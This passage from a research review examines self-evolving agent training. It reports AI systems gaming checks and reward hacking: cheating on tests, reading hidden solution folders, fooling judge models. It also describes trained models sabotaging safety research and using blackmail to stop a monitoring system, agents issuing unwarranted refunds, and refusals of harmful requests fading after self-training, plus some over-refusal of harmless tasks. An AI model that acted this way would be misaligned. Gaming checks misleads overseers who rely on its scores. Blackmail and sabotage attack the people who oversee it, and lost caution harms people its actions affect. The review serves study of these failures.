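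All these differences are small. The 5.0-point gap between the full method and ordinary GRPO amounts to six attempts out of 120. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that gap (how much it would vary by chance) would be about 6.4 points. The true figure is probably lower for these tasks, because both agents attempted the same ones. But 40 tasks are a small sample of what a bank's customers might ask, and each score appears to come from a single training run. Another run could easily change the order of the middle rows.

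The overall pattern is more persuasive than any single gap. The two runs that diagnosed the agent throughout training ranked first and second of eight. If all eight methods were equally good, this would happen by chance about one time in 28.

Evolving tasks also added three successes in 120 attempts for the smaller banking agent, four in 120 for the retail agent and four in 80 for the airline agent. Across all four comparisons, the gain was 17 successes in 440 attempts, or 3.9 percentage points. If the method made no difference, it would come out ahead in all four about once in 16 times. These comparisons test the whole method and don't isolate the effect of the diagnosis, which Wang and colleagues removed only in banking.

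The proposed mechanism also has some support, since the share of mixed groups rose from 57.7 to 61.2 per cent in banking, from 56.6 to 64.1 in retail and from 43.0 to 56.7 in airline. The airline difference is large, but the banking difference of 3.5 points is close to its standard error because the first 29 rounds contain only about 464 groups. Banking still gained as much as airline in the test. Either the content of the tasks matters as well as the number of mixed groups, or the test scores are too noisy to show the relationship.

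The agent also learned from the generated tasks. Between its first and latest group on each task, its average success rate rose from 49 to 70 per cent in retail and from 57 to 78 in airline. In banking, it rose only from 38 to 43 per cent. By step 45, the banking agent had mastered 22 of 78 generated tasks and never solved another 10.

Gao and colleagues also removed information about the agent's failures, but only in the first round. The system still wrote new tasks and repaired the demonstrations. The score on Toolathlon was 42.2 per cent without this information and 46.6 per cent with it. The differences on MCPMark and MCP-Atlas were 2.4 and 2.0 points. The 4.4-point difference on Toolathlon is larger than the 1.4 points that new tasks written without feedback gained over the fixed tasks.

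Kang and colleagues' agent beat direct training on τ²-Bench by 10.4 points, but only about 3 of those points came from the targeted tasks. The other 7 came from using separate adapters and a gate. A single adapter trained on all the targeted tasks together scored 40.9 per cent. The agent's overall lead isn't just noise. When they repeated the test three times with some randomness in the agent's choices, the agent averaged 46.1 per cent and direct training averaged 36.4, each with a margin of 3.2 points.

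The separate adapters also have about four times as many trainable parameters as the single one. To isolate the effect of targeting, the researchers would need to train the same number of adapters and a gate on untargeted tasks. Direct training was also a weak baseline in this study. It fell to 35.4 per cent after 3,840 attempts and finished at 37.8 per cent.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that tasks don't have to match the weaknesses of the agent that trains on them. They used the tasks written for their 27-billion-parameter agent to train two smaller models, whose own weaknesses were never diagnosed. On Claw-Eval-Live, a benchmark of office work, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 32.4 to 48.0 and the 9-billion-parameter model's from 58.3 to 71.7. The tasks may have helped because the models share many weaknesses, or because they were simply good practice. Yang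 and colleagues don't report a run of the full loop without diagnosis, which would help tell these explanations apart.

Together, the experiments make it likely that diagnosis during training adds a few points in customer-service work, but they don't establish the size of the effect. The larger headline gains also include the effects of imitation, extra practice and changes to the model.

### When the test influences the training

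Gao and colleagues use the same tasks to guide training and to measure progress. After each round, the agent attempts Toolathlon, MCPMark and MCP-Atlas. Its failures determine which weaknesses the next training tasks target, and the next version of the agent then takes the same tests. They disclose this and describe their scores as improvement guided by the benchmarks.

Even if no test task enters the training set, the system gets information about which skills the test requires. If the agent fails a test task because it includes apartments built in 2010 when the request says "after 2010", the system can write exercises about such boundaries. The agent did correct this mistake after the first round. The skill is useful, but the higher score partly reflects training on skills that this test happens to require. The comparison with the version without feedback has the same problem, because only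 the version with feedback received information about the test. The 4.4-point difference on Toolathlon could therefore overstate how much diagnosis would help on unfamiliar tasks.

Kang and colleagues almost certainly diagnosed their agent on test tasks as well. They report scores on 114 retail and 50 airline tasks, which are all the tasks τ²-Bench has for those services, as Wang and colleagues' training and test sets confirm. They based the diagnosis on failed attempts at this benchmark and name no separate set of tasks for it. The direct training they compared their method with probably used the same tasks, so the overlap doesn't clearly favour either side, but neither score shows how the agent would handle new requests.

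The experiment on SWE-bench Verified is cleaner because diagnosis and training used a separate set of programming tasks. The same 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.0 to 41.0 per cent, compared with 32.6 per cent for the best method from other researchers. The score of a stronger 27-billion-parameter model rose from 68.0 to 73.2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues never use test tasks to generate new ones, but they report each agent's best score across its saved versions. They save a version every two steps, which would give about 22 versions over 45 steps of training. If all 22 were equally good and each score had a chance error of 3 points, the best score would be nearly 6 points above the true level. Scores for ordinary GRPO are chosen the same way, so the gap between the two methods should be less inflated than the scores. The agents trained on evolving tasks also have a higher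 moving average over five saved versions in every setting, so picking the best version is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Yang and colleagues diagnose the agent on generated tasks held out from training and keep their three benchmarks out of the training loop. Their main agent gained 10.9 points on SkillsBench and 7.6 on Claw-Eval-Live, but only 0.8 on ClawGym-Bench, from 67.6 to 68.4. They describe the last gain as comparable to the other two.

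## How agents exploit errors in the reward

An agent's score can also rise because the agent has learned to pass checks without doing the work. This is reward exploitation, which many papers call "reward hacking". Suppose a task in a food-delivery service is to name the customer who has spent the most, and the checking script only tests whether the correct name appears somewhere in the agent's answer. An agent that can't work out the totals might reply with a list of every customer. The script would accept the list, and because training reinforces whatever earned the reward, such lists would become more likely, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

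A person reading the script would probably notice the problem. But *Agent-World* generates 5,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, so people can realistically read only a small sample of the checks. The solvability filter lets through checks that are too lenient, and during training the agent makes thousands of attempts at passing them, far more than a reviewer would make.

### How a rare exploit becomes a habit

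Suppose the agent attempts the task eight times. Once, it replies with the full list and passes. The other seven times, it tries to add up the totals and fails. Standard GRPO gives the passing attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and each failed attempt about −0.38. If four of the eight attempts had passed by finding the right customer honestly, each of those four would have had an advantage of only +1.00. An exploit therefore gets the strongest reinforcement on tasks that the agent can't yet solve honestly, and a system that targets the agent's weaknesses is designed to generate such tasks.

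Partial credit weakens this effect a little. Wang and colleagues compute the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation, so an exploit that earns 1 alongside seven failures that earn 0 has an advantage of 0.875. If each of those failures earned 0.24 for getting most of the work right, the exploit's advantage would fall to 0.665.

How soon an agent finds a flaw depends largely on how many tasks share it. Suppose the agent tries a certain exploit in 1 per cent of its attempts. If only one task has the flaw and the agent attempts it eight times, the exploit has an 8 per cent chance of ever earning a reward. If every task has the flaw, the 256 attempts in a single *Agent-World* training step give a 92 per cent chance of at least one rewarded exploit. Shared flaws are quite likely when one model writes all the checks, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

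Once all eight attempts use the exploit, training no longer strengthens it but doesn't discourage it either.

### How the loop hides an exploit

By then the agent appears to have mastered the task. The diagnosis model in *Agent-World* receives records only of failed attempts, so its diagnosis no longer includes the agent's inability to add up totals. The service also drops in the ranking of weak services and gets fewer new tasks. Testing in the arena may not reveal the problem, because the system generates the arena's tasks with the same methods and can give them the same flaw.

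When an agent masters a task, Wang and colleagues' system writes a harder variant. It works out the correct actions again, but it still checks the agent's work only by comparing databases, so it will miss the same things it missed in the old task. Gao and colleagues keep most of a task's check when they edit the task, so a flaw in the check could carry over directly. An agent could then pass increasingly difficult tasks without learning the skill they were meant to teach.

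*The Blind Curator* (2026) describes a similar problem in self-evolving agents that keep a library of skills and remove the ones that fail. This process still works when the judge makes random errors in both directions. But if the judge passes too many failures, the process stops removing bad skills beyond a sharp threshold, and collecting more data doesn't help. For example, a system that removes any skill that succeeds less than half the time should remove one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the judge passes one failure in five, however, that skill appears to succeed 52 per cent of the time, and more attempts would not correct the figure. In some conditions the agent's overall scores held steady, so they gave no sign that the removal of skills had stopped.

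### Exploits that training has found

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes an agent that learned to fool a judge model. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta that simulates a phone with email, shopping and other everyday apps. It compares every action that changes something against a reference list. Details such as which email the agent answered must match exactly, while a language model judges free text. In tasks where the agent only has to answer a question, its reply is the only action to compare, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

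When the researchers used this check as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its replies with increasingly complex code. The judge accepted these replies even though they contained no useful answer. The researchers then had the judge also assess the style of each reply, using the same criteria for every task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further ones, but give no rates from before or after the change. The exploit was easy to recognise by reading the replies, but a plausible false answer would have been much harder to spot.

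*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a weak check causes exploitation by changing only the check. In each logic puzzle, the model is given descriptions of some trains and must find a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The weak check tests only whether the rule classifies the given trains correctly, so a plain list of the eastbound trains passes. The strict check renames the trains and cars and tests the same rule again, so any answer that depends on the names fails.

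Two copies of one model were trained, each with a different check. In the copy trained with the weak check, the score on that check began to exceed the score on the strict one partway through training, and the gap kept growing. In the copy trained with the strict check, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak check caused the exploitation, though it comes from a single pair of runs on one type of puzzle.

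When the same researchers tested released models on puzzles, the models took 458 shortcuts in the ten hardest levels and 40 in the ten easiest. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Models can therefore use extra computation to find shortcuts as well as to solve problems.

A weak check doesn't always do this much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered the main tests, then trained small models on 250 short Python problems using GRPO with eight attempts per problem. Some training runs based the reward on the problems' original tests, about three per problem, while others started from the same model but used about 105 extra tests per problem.

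For the main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. After 400 steps, however, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on unfamiliar problems, scored with the extra tests. A difference of more than 0.75 points was unlikely, according to the statistical analysis. The share of rewards going to wrong programs didn't grow either, even when Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

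The weak tests still led training to reinforce wrong programs quite often. In 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every program that passed the weak tests failed the extra tests, so training reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests. Some of these programs were correct and failed because the extra tests had faults of their own. An audit of 2,821 such programs from the main model confirmed that 48 per cent were wrong.

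The two experiments probably had different results because their flaws were of different kinds. A single trick passes every logic puzzle, but the tests for each Python problem accept their own particular wrong programs, so the agent has little to generalise. Generated checks for simulated services can have both kinds of flaw. A wrong refund amount in one reference answer affects one task, whereas a judge that accepts claims because they are stated confidently affects every task it grades. Zhang's result is reassuring only for isolated flaws, and only for models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on short problems.

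Exploits can also enter an agent's training earlier, through imitation. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, had a teacher model solve arithmetic puzzles in files that also contained the test, which the teacher could alter. They kept the 15,599 runs that passed, and the teacher had cheated in about 1.2 per cent of them. When the researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then had the other six imitate the teacher's runs before reinforcement learning, and several of those learned to cheat. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96 per cent of the puzzles by the end of training. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, so the risk depends on the model.

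Many training systems select demonstrations this way. *Agent-World* begins with 40,000 recorded runs, about 480 of which would contain an exploit at the same rate of cheating. Yang and colleagues have the agent imitate its own passing attempts in every round, which could reinforce an exploit even before GRPO begins.

### How common exploitable checks are

Well-known benchmarks have many exploitable checks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attack 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told the models to cheat but didn't show them the checks' code. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22 per cent, according to a judge model whose decisions people audited. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare agents, the models found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks.

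These figures measure how often a model can cheat successfully when it tries to, not how often an agent would do so during training. Nobody tells an agent in training to cheat, but it makes many more attempts, and the reward reinforces whatever scores well. Newly generated checks have had much less scrutiny than those in a popular benchmark, so they are unlikely to be harder to exploit.

### Whether exploitation spreads to other conduct

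An agent that learns to exploit checks may begin to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims, although the training tasks had not directly taught them to do any of this.

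Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat. After 24 steps of GRPO, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly all the time. The researchers then tested them in simulated conversations and two invented workplaces. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In the other, it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned.

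One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but its other behaviour stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat, probably because it no longer associated cheating with being a bad actor. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication in which such prompts made no measurable difference. They also tried to teach the same idea in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described exploitation favourably. These runs scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models that had learned to cheat without the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

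It isn't clear how far this applies to agents in simulated services. The models in these experiments had hints about the exploits, and they cheated blatantly, for example by ending a program before the tests could run. An agent that earns rewards because a refund rule is wrong has no reason to treat its behaviour as cheating, so the wider effects may not appear. An agent that learns to claim it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't is more worrying, because it is learning to deceive.

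Cheating can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using released models whose parameters stayed fixed. Each agent had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only by breaking an explicit rule. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94 per cent broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

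Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record also cheated, probably because they could still learn a method from the record. Warnings helped more. In one experiment, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheats among 84 agents from 54 to 18. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

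Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

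In ordinary GRPO training, each attempt starts without a record of the others, so cheating can't spread this way. But some self-evolving systems turn past attempts into written lessons or skills for the agent to consult. A lesson drawn from an exploit that passed would resemble the accepted cheat in Vaid's shared record.

### Planting flaws on purpose

Most exploits are hard to count because nobody knows in advance what they look like. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known flaws and automatically recorded when an agent used one. They added flaws to 21 text games, such as a hidden file with the answer or a bug in the game's code. Twelve models exploited a planted flaw in 17.2 per cent of runs on average, and the rates for individual models ranged from 8.5 to 28.5 per cent. Models generally exploited flaws more often as the games became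 harder. In a series of Wordle games where models could remember earlier rounds, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) then applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. It added a folder with each task's solution and tests, and recorded any access to those files. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model used the folder under different instructions.

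| Model | No warning | General warning about exploits | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |

A general warning roughly halved how often four of the models used the folder, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used it more often. Naming the folder in the warning worked much better, but this is little help against flaws the developer doesn't know about.

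The method is cheap, at about $2,500 for all 2,225 runs, and the results don't depend on a judge's opinion. But the rates without a warning probably include some innocent behaviour. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests. The rates also leave out any exploits that the researchers didn't plant, so they are a lower limit on exploitation as a whole.

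Planted flaws could help reveal when an agent is exploiting errors in the reward, but they don't fix the problem. If an agent used them more often after each round of training, its rising scores would be suspect. The system would have to keep planted flaws out of the training tasks, because rewarding their use would teach the agent to exploit errors. Penalising their use might teach it to avoid only those particular flaws and continue to use others.

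### Repairing checks repeatedly

The same study that found 409 exploitable tasks also tested a way to repair them. Zeng and colleagues first move each check into a separate computer environment that receives only the files the agent was asked to produce, so the agent can't alter the check. A model that can read the check's code then searches for an exploit. If it finds one, a second model writes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if a reviewer finds that it hasn't changed the task, all known correct solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can solve the task without an exploit. The search then repeats on the repaired check.

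The researchers used the relatively weak model GPT-5.6-Luna to repair 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and stronger models to attack them. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as percentages of attempts.

| Version of the checks | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks | Successful attacks when the model can read the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separated from the agent | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
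| Separated, then repaired once | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| Separated, then repaired repeatedly | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Separation alone prevented more than half of the ordinary attacks. Repeated repair prevented most of the rest and lowered honest success by about two points. The reviews and replays before each repair seem worth keeping, because a single repair without them lowered honest success to 83.0 per cent.

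The remaining exploits are concentrated in a few tasks. Claude Opus 5 still broke 18 of the 102 tasks at least once in three attempts, and about two thirds of its attacks on those 18 tasks worked. An agent in training would find such flaws quickly. A training system can discard tasks that agents can still exploit after several repairs, but a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks can't do this as easily.

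Developers don't always need to repair every check. Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each Python problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a second, stricter set. These counts predicted which problems would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 sets of tests would have removed about half of the unearned rewards. However, generated tasks usually lack the second set of tests that this audit needs.

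### Comparing actions and records instead of relying on a judge

An agent can mislead a judge that reads its account more easily than a check that examines what it did. Froger and colleagues compared Gaia2's check with a judge model that received the same criteria and all the agent's actions, using 450 hand-labelled runs. Only 53 per cent of the runs the judge model accepted were successful, compared with 99 per cent for Gaia2's check, which uses a judge only for free text. The check also recognised 95 per cent of the successful runs, while the judge model recognised 83 per cent.

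Those runs came from agents that had not been trained to satisfy the check. During such training, an agent will gradually produce more of the runs that the check gets wrong, so the check may become less accurate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of coding agents, likewise warns that a judge's errors depend on which version of the agent it assesses.

Judges can also make the same mistake consistently. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared judge models with τ²-Bench's own scoring over 2,160 runs. Judging the same run twice gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time. But with GPT-4.1 as the judge, most errors were false passes, whatever instructions it had. Consistent errors are worse for training than random ones, because an exploit that works once will keep working.

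A stronger judge reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent repeatedly revised its own work and judged the results. It accepted every change that made the work worse. A stronger model with strict instructions accepted 40 per cent of those changes, but it also rejected 37.5 per cent of the improvements. One harmful change it accepted was a web page redesign that looked clearer but led to fewer sales.

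Comparing records also has drawbacks. Someone has to supply the correct result. For Gaia2, people wrote the reference actions for all 800 original tasks. The comparison can also reject valid alternatives, such as sending a message through a different app. If only the final database is checked, an agent that does nothing will pass any task in which nothing should change. Gaia2 avoids some of these problems by checking each change in turn, so it can detect when an agent adds an event in the wrong place and corrects it later.

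These comparisons measure how accurately checks grade finished attempts. To measure how much exploitation each kind of check causes, researchers would need to train identical agents with each one, as Helff and colleagues did for logic puzzles. No one seems to have run that experiment yet for agents in simulated services.

### Defences inside the loop

Self-evolving systems already use some of these defences. Wang and colleagues compare databases throughout training, and Gao and colleagues test each edited check on wrong solutions before they use the task. But neither project's experiments isolate the effect of these measures on exploitation. In banking, for example, Wang and colleagues varied the training tasks but kept the same check. The style check in Gaia2 was used to train an agent, but the tasks there didn't change in response to the agent's weaknesses.

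Both studies of planted flaws tested released models, and Zeng and colleagues repaired fixed benchmarks. Repeated repair inside a loop would be harder, because every round brings new checks. The repairs would also be harder to validate, since a new task may come with only one known solution, and a repair that still accepts that solution could reject other valid ones. If the system finds a flaw only after the agent has trained on it, repairing the check stops rewarding the exploit but doesn't undo what the agent learned, so the agent would need more training on the repaired task.

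When a loop relies on a judge, an easier measure is to test the judge first. *The Blind Curator* proposes inserting known defects into work and counting how many the judge passes. This shows whether the judge's errors are frequent enough to stop the system from removing bad skills. If the system retrains the agent, developers would have to repeat the test between rounds with exploits from recent attempts, because training can lead the agent to exploit errors in the judge that the original defects didn't test.

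## Lost caution and unintended capabilities

Training can also change behaviour that no check measures. An agent that earns every reward without cheating may stop refusing harmful requests, because its training tasks never include them. It may also get better at things its developers never meant to teach it, such as breaking into computers.

### Caution before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared four models trained with Absolute Zero to the Qwen2.5 models they started from. In Absolute Zero, a model writes and solves its own programming puzzles. Zhao and colleagues had trained and released the four models, two general and two for coding, with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

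Three of the tests consist of harmful requests: 400 in HarmBench, 300 in HEx-PHI and about 21,000 in SALAD-Bench. The coding models also took RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software. The table gives the percentage of safe answers (refusals for RedCode-Gen) before and after self-training.

| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0, 59.5 | 59.0, 56.3 | 75.4, 69.2 | – |
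| General, 14B | 64.8, 57.0 | 70.3, 58.7 | 78.2, 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5, 63.5 | 70.0, 59.3 | 82.1, 72.7 | 31.3, 0.6 |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5, 60.8 | 55.3, 45.0 | 73.4, 67.7 | 32.5, 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. Each drop on HarmBench amounts to only 18 to 31 answers, but SALAD-Bench is large enough that the choice of questions can't explain its drops. When Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, the HarmBench score declined gradually.

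A model's safety score can fall because the model has become more competent, even if it is no more willing to do harm. HEx-PHI counts an answer as safe unless it gets the worst of five grades. A harmful answer that doesn't deliver what the user wanted gets the second worst, so it counts as safe. Scores fell the most on RedCode-Gen, which avoids this problem because it doesn't count useless code as a refusal. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards.

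These models were not very cautious to begin with. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, repeated the experiment with three small models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They trained each model for 500 steps, either with Absolute Zero or with EVOL-RL, which applies GRPO to self-generated mathematics problems. They then gave the models 520 such requests from the AdvBench set. With EVOL-RL, the refusal rate fell from 99.0 to 69.9 per cent for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7 to 75.4 for Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2 to 72.1 for Llama-3.2-1B. Absolute Zero had a similar effect. Most of the decline came in the first 200 steps.

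Both studies used models that solve puzzles, not agents that work in simulated services. Shao and colleagues also tested AgentGen, which generates environments and planning tasks, then trains a model on them. The resulting version of Llama-3.1-70B behaved less safely than the original on 2,000 agent tasks.

### A computer-use agent that stopped refusing

SEAgent, which operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, is closer to the systems in the earlier sections. A second model generates tasks that get harder as the agent improves, and training concentrates on the steps that caused recent failures. Shao and colleagues tested the agent before and after this training on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. It completed an unsafe action in 39.5 per cent of cases before training and 55.3 per cent after.

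In one case, a user wanted to put a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, but the trained agent opened an image editor and began the task. In the scenario about phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, the rate of unsafe completions rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent. The rate rose in eight of the ten scenarios, stayed at zero in one, and fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent in the one about reCAPTCHA, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Each scenario has only about 14 cases, so the figures for individual scenarios are rough.

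Some of the increase probably comes from greater skill. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 13.0 to 40.5 per cent in a code editor and from 4.4 to 31.8 per cent in a word processor, so it could finish more of the harmful tasks it attempted. But greater skill can't explain why it stopped refusing. A judge model that assessed what the agent was trying to do, whether or not it succeeded, also rated the agent less safe in most scenarios.

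### Losing caution without retraining

The largest drop in refusals in the same paper came without retraining, in a different system with a confusingly similar name, SE-Agent. This system writes down strategies from past work and consults them later. Using Qwen3-Coder-480B, it worked through 50 software repairs three times and saved what it had learned. With these notes in its prompt, the model refused 54.4 per cent of the RedCode-Gen requests, compared with 99.4 per cent without them. It fully carried out 20.6 per cent, up from 0.6 per cent.

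The model's parameters never changed, so deleting the notes would restore the original behaviour. The notes also came with a longer prompt that urged the model to learn from earlier successes. Shao and colleagues didn't test that prompt with irrelevant notes, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the notes themselves. Telling the model to treat the notes only as references raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

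Memory can also change an agent's behaviour abruptly. At a simulated customer-service desk, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to give refunds that customers weren't entitled to. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds that agents become easier to misuse after gathering experience on harmless web and household tasks.

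*SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues compare overall scores without tracing individual failures to particular changes in the agent, so some failures could be due to chance or to something other than self-evolution. This objection matters most for individual cases, because the drops in refusal are too large and consistent to be due to chance alone.

### Why caution fades

These systems reward agents for completing tasks. If an agent refuses a legitimate task in one of eight attempts and completes it in the other seven, standard GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of −2.65, which rightly discourages it. But if training includes no requests that the agent should refuse, nothing in the reward preserves its ability to refuse them.

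This can't be the whole explanation, because a puzzle about reversing a list gives a model no reason to refuse. Shao and colleagues looked for harmful content in the puzzles and solutions from Absolute Zero and found none. They then trained the smaller coding model to imitate the correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5 to 52.3 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. They suggest that pressure to optimise for the task is the main cause. The result also shows that a model can lose caution without being rewarded for completing tasks, as long as it practises only completing them.

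Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a fixed set of examples, can have the same effect. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training seven chat models on several harmless datasets, three times each. Training on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs, and the share of harmful requests the models carried out typically rose by 22 points. Datasets of narrow tasks, such as mathematics problems, mostly changed that share by a few points. Changing only the random seed could shift the result by up to 26 points, so a comparison based on one run per model is quite uncertain.

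Liu and colleagues measured drops of about 25 points with programming puzzles, which should do little harm by that pattern. This may be because most of the fine-tuning runs trained only small adapters, and updating all of a model's parameters weakened refusal more. Tasks in simulated services may be riskier than puzzles because they consist of everyday requests that the agent learns to carry out.

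Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that models became less cautious after ordinary fine-tuning on web navigation and coding, refusing fewer harmful tasks and carrying out more of them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.3-70B in a fictional workplace where it could leak information. The original model did so in 4.6 per cent of runs, and a version trained on harmless records of tool use did so in 15.5 per cent. Training on records from an agent with bad intentions raised the rate to about 24 per cent, even after the researchers had filtered out the harmful actions. A training system that keeps every demonstration that passes its check could therefore teach agents unintended behaviour along with the intended skill.

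### Training an agent to refuse

Many of Wang and colleagues' training tasks counter this habit of complying by rewarding the agent for refusing requests that the company's rules forbid.

It isn't known whether this preserves caution in general, because Wang and colleagues report only how many tasks their agents pass and don't test the agents on harmful requests. Turning down an ineligible customer also takes a different kind of judgment from refusing a harmful request. The agent can look up the eligibility rule in the bank's documents, but a request to write a threatening letter to a neighbour may not break any of the bank's rules.

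*Agent-World* doesn't report refusal rates for harmful requests. Its closest measure is a part of BFCL V4 in which none of the available functions fits the request, so the agent should not call any. The smaller agent scored 80.2 per cent, compared with 77.2 for Qwen3-8B without this training, and the larger one scored 81.0, compared with 79.4 for Qwen3-14B. The training therefore didn't make the agents call tools indiscriminately. But the test doesn't measure whether they would refuse to use a suitable tool for fraud, which is much harder than not calling an unsuitable one.

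A self-evolving loop can also target safety directly. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trains an agent on its own unsafe attempts. Across five kinds of harm in AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step tasks, the original agent complied with 64 to 78 per cent of requests and the trained one with 9 to 16 per cent. On AgentDojo, where emails or web pages contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, the trained agent completed 34 to 43 per cent of the tasks, up from 9 to 16 per cent, but at least half of the hijacking attempts still worked. The results suggest that this kind of training need not make agents less cautious if some of the tasks reward safe behaviour.

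Another option is to give the agent a tool for refusing. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused AgentHarm tasks as plain tool-calling agents. With a refusal tool and a step for thinking about safety, they refused more than 90 per cent of the harmful tasks without any extra training. They also refused 19 and 24 per cent of the harmless ones, which would be a serious problem in customer service.

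Liu and colleagues try to keep the original refusals intact during training. They break down the model's internal activity into many small components, called features, and find those that contribute most to refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 2 per cent of features qualify. When the researchers switched these off in the Llama model, refusals fell from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. They then add a penalty during self-training for any change in the activity of the selected features:

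training objective = task objective − λ × change in the selected features

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the refusal rate stayed above 95 per cent and the models improved at their tasks about as much as without it. A more direct method, which used a separate model to reward safe answers, preserved less caution and reduced the improvement.

This result calls for caution. The paper gives λ as 0.1 for the main experiment but recommends 0.8 elsewhere. In its test of different values, the refusal rate reached only about 90 per cent at 0.5. At the recommended setting, the Llama model also refused up to 18 per cent of ordinary requests. The tests used direct questions, so they don't show whether the method would stop an agent from doing harm through its tools.

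Repairing caution after training has worked less well. Shao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter general model on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Its HarmBench score recovered from 59.5 to 62.8 per cent, still below the original 64.0. In a self-evolving system, developers would have to repeat this training after every round that weakened the agent's caution. Hahm and colleagues avoid retraining by starting the agent's responses with automatically chosen text that steers it towards refusing harmful requests. They report that this made the agents much safer without making them less effective.

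### Creating an ability or revealing one

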